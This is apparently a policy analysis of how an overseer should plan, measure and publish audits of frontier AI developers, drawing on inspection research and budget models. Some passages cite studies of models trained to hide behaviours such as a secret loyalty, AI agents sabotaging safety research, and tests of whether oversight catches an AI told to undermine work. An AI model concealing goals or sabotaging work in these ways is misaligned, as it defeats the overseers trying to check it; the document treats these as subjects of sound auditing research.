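A simple model helps to weigh these arguments. An overseer has 4,000 hours for ten developers, each with a 20% chance of a serious fault, so there are two faults on average. After h useful hours at a faulty developer, auditors have found the fault with probability

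1 − exp(−h ÷ 1,000)

where exp is the exponential function. This probability is 33% after 400 hours and 63% after 1,000. Each hour is worth slightly less than the one before. The first 400 hours add 33 percentage points and the next 400 add only 22.

The average number of faults found is the number of audits × 0.2 × the probability of finding a fault. This gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.330 = 0.66 for ten audits of 400 hours, and 4 × 0.2 × 0.632 = 0.51 for four audits of 1,000 hours. The ten shorter audits find more faults on average because the early hours of an audit are the most productive, and ten audits have more early hours than four.

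The result changes if the first 300 hours of each audit go to access and preparation and reveal nothing. The short audits then have 100 useful hours each and find 0.19 faults in total, while the long ones have 700 useful hours each and find 0.40. Four is also the best number of equal audits for this budget, since three or five would find about 0.39. Ten audits would find more than four only if preparation took less than about 137 hours per audit. Nobody seems to have published how long preparation takes at a frontier developer, but a team of six works 300 hours in little more than a week.

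Two other assumptions can also reverse the basic result. In the table, each row after the first makes one change to the basic model.

| | Faults found by ten audits of 400 hours | Faults found by four audits of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Preparation takes 300 hours per audit | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Auditors need two clues to find a fault | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Overseer knows which four developers are riskiest | 0.66 | 0.88 |

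The basic formula assumes that a single clue reveals a fault and that auditors find such clues at a steady rate of one per 1,000 hours. Auditors may need two clues to detect a well-hidden fault, for example an unexplained computing bill and a gap in the logs from the same week. If they find clues at the same rate but need two, the long audits do better even if no audit requires preparation time.

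In the last row, the developers are no longer equally risky. Four have a 35% chance of a serious fault and the other six have a 10% chance, so the average is still 20%. The overseer should then spend all its time on the risky four. Even if it spends 1,000 hours at one of them and finds nothing, that developer is still more likely to have a serious fault than an unvisited developer with a 10% risk. The overseer loses this advantage if it is wrong about which four are risky.

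The model also weakens the deterrence argument for examining more developers. When preparation takes 300 hours, a faulty developer has a 10% chance of detection under ten short audits and a 20% chance under four long ones, if it cannot predict whom the overseer will choose. A visit too short to find anything should not deter a developer that understands how audits work.

A clean report from a short audit is also weak evidence that a developer has no serious fault. If auditors find nothing in 100 useful hours, the chance of a serious fault falls only from 20% to 18%. If they still find nothing after 700 useful hours, it falls to 11%.

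The best plan for 4,000 hours finds only a fifth of the faults, so the size of the budget matters at least as much as how the overseer divides it. With 8,000 hours and the same preparation time, the best plan is eight audits of 1,000 hours, which find 0.81 faults. The extra hours should therefore go to more audits of the same length. Breadth may become the better choice as auditors get to know the companies and need less preparation. If preparation falls to 100 hours for every company, ten short audits find 0.52 faults and four long ones find 0.47.

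The model's least realistic assumption is that every fault is equally harmful. A fault at a developer with the most capable AI models could matter more than several elsewhere, which would be another reason to examine fewer developers in greater depth.

### Choosing developers by risk or at random

An overseer that cannot audit every developer can pick those that look most dangerous or choose at random. Suppose two of ten developers are at fault and the overseer picks three at random. The chance that it picks neither is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%, so it has a 53% chance of auditing at least one of them. But an audit can miss a fault, and if each audit of a faulty developer has a 63% chance of finding the fault, the overseer has only about a 35% chance of finding at least one.

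An overseer with good information could do much better by choosing the two developers that look worst. But if it always acts on its suspicions, it may never discover that they are wrong, and developers may learn which warning signs to avoid. A lottery is harder to game, but it can leave some developers unexamined for years. A developer with a 30% chance of selection each year has a 17% chance of going five years without being selected.

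Tax authorities also use random audits to estimate how many people break the rules and how much they underpay. In its National Research Program, the IRS divides tax returns into groups, for example by income, and audits a random sample from each. Analysts multiply each result by the number of similar returns it represents, and add an estimate of the income the auditors missed. The IRS also uses the results to improve the formulas that select returns for its risk-based audits.

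This method needs large samples. If 2,000 of 10,000 randomly chosen returns contain errors, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a margin of less than one percentage point. An overseer of ten AI developers cannot approach this precision. If it audits three at random and finds one at fault, the total number at fault could be anything from one to eight, and a standard 95% confidence interval excludes none of these numbers. Even if all three are clean, half of the ten could be at fault, since the overseer would still draw three clean developers from such a group about one time in 12.

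With so few developers, random selection is useful mainly for keeping them on their guard and testing the overseer's suspicions. The public cannot learn from it how common serious faults are.

### Factory inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared random inspections with ones the environmental regulator chose. The researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random.

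The plants inspected twice as often complied with pollution rules only slightly more often than the others. The random inspections also found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself, which suggested that the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants.

The experiment both added inspections and took away the regulator's discretion over them. To separate the two effects, the economists modeled a regulator that knows roughly how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimated that the regulator used its discretion aggressively, inspecting half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, the inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

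The factor of three comes from the model, so it depends on the assumption that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution. A corrupt regulator could use the same discretion to protect its friends. The regulator in the study achieved its result despite poor information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The result is a reason not to measure a programme by its number of visits, but the factor of three probably does not carry over to AI developers. Gujarat's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants, so it has much to gain from knowing which ones to visit. An overseer of ten developers has less to gain from choosing among companies and more from choosing which systems and records to examine inside each one. Its hunches may also be worse at first, because it has little history of violations to draw on.

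### When the audited company pays

Another experiment in Gujarat tested whether auditors would report honestly if the plants they audited no longer hired and paid them. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit a private auditor's report every year, so coverage is complete on paper. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its pollution. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. For most plants this was less than an honest audit would have cost, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

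The experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. For a randomly chosen half, the economists made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent engineers unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate these checks showed them to be.

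Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The changes made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

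This experiment reduced pollution without adding audits, whereas doubling inspections in the other experiment achieved little. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different kinds of examination. The new flat fee probably also made audits deeper, since auditors could afford to take all their measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

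Under Illinois's planned system, frontier developers will choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under the old Gujarat system. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the findings, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Gujarat required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but these rules did not stop false reporting.

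Repeating a sample of an auditor's work would be the easiest of the four changes to copy. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on an AI model, much as the engineers repeated the pollution readings. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safety team has the power to stop a release, which would not show that either had cheated. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because so few organisations can do the work.

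### Bigger teams on fewer oil platforms

Bad weather in the Gulf of Mexico has created a nearly direct test of depth against breadth. US inspectors fly by helicopter to check each offshore oil and gas platform at least once a year. When storms close part of a district, inspectors due to go there join colleagues on flights to other platforms. On those days, larger teams inspect fewer platforms, for reasons unrelated to the platforms' safety.

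In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) studied about 2,000 inspections of offshore oil and gas platforms between 2003 and 2010, around 70% of them carried out by a single inspector. They used differences in wind speed across one large district to estimate the effect of adding an inspector, and found that it led to more sanctions and more severe ones. The increase in severity was larger than the average sanction from a whole inspection, so two inspectors would have imposed heavier sanctions in total by visiting one platform together than by visiting two separately.

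Part of the explanation is that two people can check more equipment than one. A pair may also be harder to influence. Platform staff have reportedly told inspectors that they would lose a bonus or a job over a violation. Auditors who share a building with a developer's engineers for months could face similar pressure, which is a reason to send at least two.

The study gives less reason to send a tenth auditor than a second, because it mostly measures the effect of adding a second inspector to a short visit. It also gives no firm evidence that platforms became safer. Accidents fell considerably after visits by larger teams, but they were so rare that the fall could have been due to chance.

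### Moving supervisors to the largest banks

Banks resemble frontier developers more closely than oil platforms do, since the largest banks are complicated companies under continuous supervision. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, analysed the hours that US Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank. Supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that supervision causes banks to fail. The economists therefore used differences in hours that did not depend on the bank's own condition, such as those that arise when other banks in its district need more attention.

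Doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank reduces its chance of severe distress the following year by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. The average chance is 5.3%. At the riskiest banks, the estimated reduction is 8 points. Supervising a bank that is 10% larger takes about 6% more resources. If the same relationship holds over a wider range, a bank ten times as large needs about four times as much supervision.

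After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted its attention towards large banks. The share of staff time spent on smaller banks fell by roughly half. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift reduced risk at the large banks but raised it more at the smaller ones, so the average bank became riskier.

The Federal Reserve could still have been right to concentrate on the largest banks, because the failure of one can damage the whole economy. An AI overseer that concentrates on the largest developers needs a similar justification. Size would be a weak justification if a smaller developer's model could give someone just as much help making a biological weapon.

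These estimates depend on a detailed economic model and on data from many banks, some of which failed. An overseer of AI developers has no comparable data, so it cannot yet calculate how much risk an extra hour of auditing removes.

### How inspectors' schedules affect their findings

Inspectors also find less when they are tired or in a hurry. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections, mostly of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had already spent many hours inspecting that day, and when a visit threatened to keep them past their usual finishing time. In an earlier version of the research, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), each further inspection in a day led to 3.15% fewer reported violations, and a risk of working late led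 to about 5% fewer. At the first rate, an inspector would report around 12% fewer violations on the fifth visit of the day than on the first, even if the kitchens were equally dirty.

For each additional violation inspectors reported at one business, they also reported 1.5% more at the next. An AI auditor who has just left a badly run developer might likewise be unusually strict with the next one. This is a disadvantage of sending the same people to many companies, although they also learn from comparing them.

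The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to audits that last for months, since a tired auditor can look again the next day. But AI auditors can face deadlines too. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, so its staff would have struggled to follow up on anything they noticed on the last afternoon.

### Do inspections improve large companies?

Even a thorough inspection may not change how a large company behaves. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) summarise their earlier research on US factories between 1992 and 1998, which found that inspections leading to penalties reduced injuries at smaller workplaces, especially those with fewer than 100 workers and no union. They found no preventive effect at workplaces with more than 250 workers. Large factories may already have had safety staff who dealt with the most obvious hazards, or the fines may have been too small to matter. Either explanation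 could apply to a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue.

Accounting firms are a closer comparison, since regulators inspect the largest ones every year. According to IFAC, which represents accountants, the share of inspected audit files with at least one finding fell from 42% in 2016 to 32% in 2020. Audits may have improved, or regulators may have picked less risky files, and some critics accused regulators of going easy on the firms. IFAC suggests, without data, that inspections could even make some auditors less careful, because a firm that has passed may worry less about its other clients.

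Even if inspections make accounting firms more careful, AI developers may improve less. Accounting firms can prepare by following detailed auditing standards, whereas a developer that expects an audit may not know what to improve.

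## Which figures should an oversight body publish?

An oversight body that publishes only its coverage rate will look worse if it does four long audits instead of ten short ones, even if the long ones find twice as many faults. Publishing seven measures is fairer, as long as the body also reports how long its auditors' conclusions stay valid and how often the auditors miss faults.

### Seven measures

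| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by type of audit | Developers whose broadest audit was of a given type ÷ audit population | Dated list of developers; a published definition of each type | How many developers had a full-scope, limited or single-issue audit, or none? |
| Weighted coverage | Combined weight of audited developers ÷ combined weight of all developers | Computing power, users or assessed risk for every developer | How much of the industry's activity did auditors reach? |
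| Risk-area grid | One cell per developer and risk area, with the assurance level or a dash | Scope and assurance level of each audit, area by area | What did nobody examine? |
| Staff hours | Median, lowest and highest hours per audit, for each type | Auditors' time sheets | How much work went into a typical audit? |
| Access granted | Requests granted in full and on time ÷ requests made | Log of requests, dates and outcomes | Did auditors see what they asked to see? |
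| Time since last full-scope audit | Reporting date − date when auditors finished gathering evidence | That date for each developer, or "never" | Whose last broad examination is old or missing? |
| Findings fixed and verified | Findings that auditors confirmed as fixed ÷ findings due for fixing | Findings, deadlines and results of follow-up checks | Did the audits change anything? |

Suppose a body is responsible for ten developers, A to J, and audits eight of them in a year. C refuses an audit, and the body does not get to J. The grid below uses the four risk areas that Brundage and colleagues recommend, and its numbers are their assurance levels.

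| Developer | Broadest audit | Deliberate misuse | Unintended behaviour | Information security | Social harms, such as addiction to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full-scope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Limited | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| C | Refused | – | – | – | – |
| D | Full-scope | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Limited | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| F | Single-issue | 1 | – | – | – |
| G | Limited | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| H | Single-issue | – | 1 | – | – |
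| I | Single-issue | 1 | – | – | – |
| J | None | – | – | – | – |
| **Examined** | **8 of 10** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

The plain coverage rate is 80%, but only two developers had a full-scope audit. Auditors examined 17 of the 40 cells and reached level 2 in six of them. Seven developers could have poor protection against theft of their models without any auditor knowing.

An overseer can raise its reported coverage by type by calling a short review "full-scope". Loose labels are easy to find in AI research. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits, describes an audit that claimed to examine whole systems for recognising skin cancer but measured only the performance of the models inside them. Publishing a list of areas makes such mislabelling harder, though an auditor could still spend only ten minutes on each area. The assurance level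 in each cell would reveal how shallow the review was, if someone other than the auditor checks the levels.

The overseer can also manipulate weighted coverage by trying several weights and publishing the best result, so it should choose the weight before the year starts. Developers supply most of the data, so they can distort the figure too by understating their computing power.

The eight audits took 80, 120, 200, 600, 700, 1,800, 2,400 and 3,000 hours. The median is 650, but it hides the difference between types of audit. The median was 120 hours for single-issue audits and 700 for limited audits, while the two full-scope audits took 1,800 and 3,000. Auditors can inflate these figures by working slowly or padding their time sheets.

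Auditors made 275 requests for access, and developers granted 208 of them (76%) in full and on time. Auditors can raise this share by asking only for what they expect to get, as can developers by narrowing the scope before the first request. For example, OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was outside the scope of METR's investigation, so OpenAI could have granted every in-scope request without revealing anything about it.

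A developer that refuses the whole audit, like C, does not lower the 76%, so the body should list such refusals separately. It should also describe the most serious individual refusals, since one withheld incident log can matter more than 50 granted documents. Checklists of access also have gaps. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the voluntary standard AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people involved.

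It is better for the overseer to list the date of each developer's last full-scope audit, with "never" where there is none, than to publish the average time since those audits. Suppose A had its last one three months ago, D seven months ago and B 19 months ago. The average is under ten months, but it is misleading because it leaves out the seven developers that have never had one.

The main risk in counting fixed findings is taking the developer's word that they are fixed. In the example, developers say they have fixed 40 of 50 findings, and auditors have confirmed 25. METR wrote two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One covered the report as it stood on April 27, and the other, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. An overseer should treat expected changes as promises until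 someone has checked them.

Auditors could also raise the share of fixed findings by reporting many trivial faults, so serious findings need a separate figure. In the example, auditors have confirmed fixes for only four of the 12 serious findings. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) suggests also tracking how often a problem recurs, which would reveal fixes that did not last after the audit.

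### When conclusions expire

An audit's conclusion holds until a material change, meaning a change that could make the conclusion false. An overseer can measure how much of the year its conclusions were valid:

valid coverage = developer-days under a valid conclusion ÷ (developers × days in the period)

Suppose each of the eight audited developers makes a material change 60 days after its audit. Coverage is 80%, but a valid conclusion covers only 8 × 60 = 480 of 10 × 365 = 3,650 developer-days, or 13%. Even that figure overstates coverage, because it counts a developer as covered if auditors examined only one area. Counting each cell of the grid separately gives 17 × 60 = 1,020 of 40 × 365 = 14,600 area-days, or 7%.

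The 60 days should start when auditors stop gathering evidence. If they then take 45 days to write the report and agree on deletions with the developer, readers can rely on it for only 15 days. METR published its review of the February risk report on May 8, 2026. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models so, as METR pointed out, it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its pilot at four companies, gives an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. Every audit should at least publish the dates of its assessment window.

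Reviewing material changes after an audit is a less expensive way to raise valid coverage than running more full audits. Suppose auditors finish all eight audits on January 1 and review each material change afterwards. If changes come every 60 days and each review takes 15 days, a conclusion lapses for 15 days after each change and then holds for 45. Each audited developer would be covered for 285 days of the year, so valid coverage would rise from 13% to 62%, while the plain coverage rate would stay at 80%.

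*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that frequent audits also distract developers' staff from safety work, because interviews, document requests and follow-up take up their time. Brundage and colleagues would review each matter according to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would monitor settings that can change daily.

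Vague conclusions can raise valid coverage because they tend to stay true for longer. "The company has a written security policy" may stay true for years, while "the assistant refuses to write malicious software" could become false next week. An overseer can also inflate the figure by raising the threshold for a material change until almost nothing meets it.

### What should count as a material change?

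Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. A fall in a safety score is an unreliable trigger, because scores vary even when nothing has changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five runs of the same safety test on each model varied enough for a "lucky" or "unlucky" run to affect the conclusion. The amount of extra training is also a poor guide, because the paper found that fine-tuning (a relatively small amount of further training) can make a model less safe.

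It makes more sense to start from the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, safety settings and method of deployment. An overseer could suspend a conclusion when any of the following affects one of its conditions:

- The developer starts using a more capable model, even if only internally.
- It trains the audited model further.
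- It removes or loosens a safeguard.
- It gives the model new tools, permissions or groups of users.
- It changes who can approve or stop a release.
- A serious incident occurs, or tests reveal an unexpected gain in ability.

A change may affect some conclusions and not others. Letting an assistant search the web could undermine a conclusion about misuse but would rarely affect one about who can stop a release. The auditor should decide whether a suspended conclusion still holds, since the developer would usually prefer that it did. The overseer should also set a maximum life for conclusions, perhaps six months for those about a model's behaviour and a year for those about management procedures, because many small changes can add up. At the lower assurance levels, auditors mostly learn about changes from the developer, so valid coverage is only as reliable as the developer's reporting.

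### Do auditors notice faults?

None of these measures shows whether auditors notice problems. An overseer can test this by planting faults, repeating audits, or reviewing earlier audits after an incident.

Planted faults give two rates:

detection rate = planted faults found ÷ faults planted

false-alarm rate = clean items flagged ÷ clean items examined

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an openly available model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was hidden. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best tool, in which another model wrote varied opening passages for the tested model to continue.

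The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations. The experiment can therefore show which tools work best on a known set of faults, but not what share of accidental faults an auditor would find. The success rates also come only from models with hidden behaviours, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

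Omitting the false-alarm rate matters because an auditor can detect every fault by objecting to everything. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes an AI auditor that rejected all 30 pieces of work it examined. It was right about 20 of them, but a program that rejected everything without reading it would have done equally well. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for grading audits in which any measured detection rate is reported with a false-alarm rate.

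Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the detection and false alarm rates of AI auditors reading computer programs. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Combining 20 readings by three families of models raised detection to 48.2% and false alarms to 36.0%. All the defective programs had already passed some basic tests, so these were the harder cases.

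In another of Dong's experiments, a simple automated check compared the numbers in research reports with their sources. It flagged all 49 reports with mismatched numbers and none of the 25 in which the report and its sources contained the same error. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. An overseer that planted only mismatched numbers would have concluded that the simple check was perfect. Dong also found that some supposedly clean items contained real defects, which the AI auditor had flagged. An overseer that plants faults should therefore read every apparent false alarm before counting it.

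With one senior manager's agreement, auditors could plant a few false incident records or an unexplained computing bill in copies of a company's files. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a developer's own oversight would catch an AI system that researchers had told to undermine their work. That test would examine controls in actual use, so it would be more realistic than a laboratory exercise but riskier. The results would be imprecise because there are so few audits. If auditors find nine of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 68%.

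Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that people fully identified only 17% of deliberate flaws in research records, and that combining two audits raised the mean score, which gives half credit for partial answers, from 21.9% to 33.9%. A second audit is also useful for estimating how many faults both teams missed. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the method for software, where it is called the Lincoln index:

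estimated total faults = faults found by team 1 × faults found by team 2 ÷ faults found by both

If one team finds 10 faults, a second team finds 12, and 6 faults are common to both, the estimated total is 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The second team must not see the first team's results, and the developer must not fix anything between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* adds that the estimate may be of little value if developers change the code quickly, which is a serious limitation for AI.

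The formula also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 faults, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 20 faults, and about 16 of these are found by both, so the estimate is only about 24. The estimate will also be too low if both teams look in the same obvious places, because they will find and miss the same faults.

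The second team should therefore use different methods. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether relatively cheap AI models could rediscover 95 real security flaws in software. On average, one attempt by a model found 68% of the flaws it found in four. One attempt by each of four models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best single model. Forty attempts found 84 flaws and missed the other 11. Using real flaws makes the test more realistic than using planted ones, but it includes only flaws that somebody had already found.

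Two teams may also disagree on a judgement, as METR and Anthropic did over whether Anthropic's risk report supported its conclusion. Such a disagreement means that at least one team is wrong or that the standard is unclear, but it doesn't show which of these is the case.

Finally, an overseer can take each serious incident and ask whether an earlier audit could have caught its cause:

share caught earlier = incidents whose cause an audit had reported ÷ incidents whose cause existed during an audit and was in its scope

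If a body finds four incidents that meet the second condition, and auditors had reported the cause of one, the share is 25%. That probably understates how good the auditors are, because a fault that they find and the developer fixes may never cause an incident. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that reviews of past defects are lagging indicators, so they identify problems only after the harm. The figure also depends on developers recording incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has called on developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

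### One score or a short table?

An overseer with so many figures may want to combine them into one score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for developers' written safety policies and publishes its weights. Whether outsiders repeat the developer's evaluations counts for 15% of one part of the score. OpenAI got 25% on this item because its policy committed it to outside testing only when OpenAI considered it necessary. Readers who think the item deserves more weight can recalculate the total.

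But the choice of weights can decide the ranking. The table scores developers A and B from the earlier example on three measures.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas examined | 100% | 50% |
| Access requests granted | 60% | 90% |
| Findings fixed and verified | 40% | 80% |
| **Score if risk areas count for 60% and the others for 20% each** | **80** | **64** |
| **Score if risk areas count for 20% and the others for 40% each** | **60** | **78** |

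If the last two measures share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first whenever risk areas get more than about 41% of the total weight. The overseer cannot determine from the data whether risk areas should get 35% or 45%.

A single score does have advantages. Legislators and customers may not read seven figures, and developers will advertise whichever one makes them look best. A company's board will also find it hard to ignore a falling score. But when results are combined into one score, a strong result in one area can hide a weak one in another. Developer A could come first with 80 points although it has verifiably fixed only 40% of its findings.

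An oversight body could prevent this by scoring each developer by its worst measure, much as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an audit by its weakest property. B would then lead 50 to 40, but fixing its remaining findings would not raise its score.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calculates a composite safety score for each of ten AI models, but cautions that the score depends on how the results are combined and that comparisons are most informative one indicator at a time. A short table is also better than a single score for comparing AI developers, because there are few enough for readers to look at each one. If a law requires a score, the oversight body should fix the weights in advance and show how the ranking changes under other weights.

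### Confidentiality with ten developers

Totals and averages normally hide individual companies' figures, but they do so poorly in a group this small. Suppose the body reports that the developers with full-scope audits have 40% of the group's computing power. The grid shows that these are A and D. A knows its own share is 30%, so it can work out that D's is 10%. Publishing a range, such as 35–45%, reveals less.

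Replacing company names with codes would not help much, because many people could guess which developer has 30% of the computing power. Codes work better for findings. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) protects undisclosed security flaws by using anonymous labels for the types of weakness in its public tables, but leaves the counts unchanged so readers can still check the arithmetic.

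An oversight body could instead report on the industry as a whole. METR planned in 2025 to combine its assessments of individual companies into public industry-wide ones. Companies may be more candid if readers cannot trace a bad result to them, but then customers and legislators cannot tell which company to worry about.

An overseer should name the developers and publish which areas its auditors examined, at what level and when. These facts reveal little about how a company builds its models. Details of a security weakness can wait until the developer has fixed it. If a developer insists on a deletion, the report should show where text was removed. METR's private report on the Hugging Face breach had over 100 excerpts of the AI agents' reasoning. METR could quote only 30 in the public report, so it paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in special brackets. METR states in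 both the public report and its report on the four companies that it notes every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers need a statement like this from the auditor because they cannot judge the importance of text they have not seen.

### A model annual table

The body in the example could fit its results on one page, with the grid of named developers printed underneath. All the figures are invented.

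| Measure | Result for the year | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit population | 10 developers | Rule and date of the list stated |
| Coverage by broadest audit | Full-scope 2; limited 3; single-issue 3; none 2 | C refused; the body did not approach J |
| Coverage weighted by computing power | Any audit 80–90%; full-scope 35–45% | Ranges protect individual developers |
| Risk areas examined | 17 of 40 cells; 6 at level 2 or above | Weakest areas: social harms (2 developers), information security (3) |
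| Staff hours per audit | Full-scope 1,800 and 3,000; limited, median 700 (600–2,400); single-issue, median 120 (80–200) | 8,900 hours in total |
| Access granted | 208 of 275 requests (76%) | 45 granted late or in part, 22 refused; excludes C |
| Last full-scope audit | Within a year 2; 19 months ago 1; never 7 | Counted from the end of evidence gathering |
| Findings fixed and verified | 25 of 50 (50%); serious findings 4 of 12 (33%) | Developers say they have fixed 40 |
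| Valid coverage | 480 of 3,650 developer-days (13%) | No conclusion still valid on December 31 |
| Planted faults | Found 9 of 20 (45%); false alarms on 3 of 20 clean items (15%) | 95% interval for detection: 23–68% |
| Repeat audit of D | First team found 10 faults, second team 12, both 6 | Estimated total 20; the second team's extra findings are not in the rows above |
| Later incidents | Auditors had reported the cause of 1 of 4 | Only causes that existed during an audit and were in its scope |
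| Deletions from public reports | 4 | Auditors considered none important to their conclusions |

From the second year on, the table should also show the previous year's results. If the body changes a definition, such as what counts as a full-scope audit, it should recalculate the old results under the new definition, as OSHA did with its weighted inspections.

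## How could an audit programme for frontier developers be built?

An overseer could audit twelve frontier developers every year for at least $6.4 million to $8.8 million, based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues. That is little money for this industry. Finding auditors who have the skills, are independent of the developers and can keep the developers' secrets is harder than funding the audits. So is making audits by different teams comparable.

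### Twelve developers and a calendar

The overseer starts with a dated register of developers, drawn up under a published rule. The register includes companies that seem to qualify but have not filed, and marks them as disputed. Someone outside the audit teams has to approve removing a developer from the register or moving it to a class with lighter audits.

In this invented example, the register has twelve developers. Developers 1 to 4 are close to the state of the art and get level 2 audits. Developers 5 to 12 get level 1 audits.

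Every developer would have at least a limited audit each year, covering deliberate misuse and information security, because criminals can misuse or steal a lesser developer's model too. The auditors would also ask for a list of all the models the developer runs, including those only its own staff use.

A full-scope audit also covers unintended behaviour and social harms. The four leaders have a full-scope audit every year, while the other eight developers alternate yearly between full-scope and limited audits. The table shows when each audit starts in year 1. In year 2, developers 5 to 8 swap places with developers 9 to 12 in this schedule.

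| Quarter | Level 2, full-scope | Level 1, full-scope | Level 1, limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Developer 1 | Developer 5 | Developer 9 |
| April–June | Developer 2 | Developer 6 | Developer 10 |
| July–September | Developer 3 | Developer 7 | Developer 11 |
| October–December | Developer 4 | Developer 8 | Developer 12 |

Developers know these dates in advance, because they need time to collect documents and free up staff for interviews. Releases and incidents can happen at any time, so the overseer also reserves 2,000 hours for eight extra reviews of about 250 hours each. Twelve developers will probably produce more than eight events worth reviewing, so the overseer should publish an order of priority. Serious incidents could come first, then more capable models at the four leading developers (even if only staff use them), then releases by the other eight.

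Finally, the overseer keeps 400 hours for four unannounced checks on randomly chosen dates. It draws a developer by lot for each check, always from all twelve, so a developer that has just been checked is as likely as any other to be drawn next. Each developer has a 29% chance of at least one check in a year. Two auditors might arrive and ask for 20 randomly chosen incident records, then check that customers are using the model that auditors last examined.

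Brundage and colleagues list unannounced inspections only under level 4, but a small check like this requires only a law or contract that obliges the developer to let the auditors in. It does not require level 4's tamper-evident records or tests of chips.

### The budget, and half the budget

At $300,000 to $600,000 for each level 1 audit and $1 million for each level 2 audit, the twelve regular audits cost between

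4 × $1 million + 8 × $300,000 = $6.4 million

and

4 × $1 million + 8 × $600,000 = $8.8 million

Both totals use the lowest price for level 2. If those audits cost $1.5 million each, both totals rise by $2 million.

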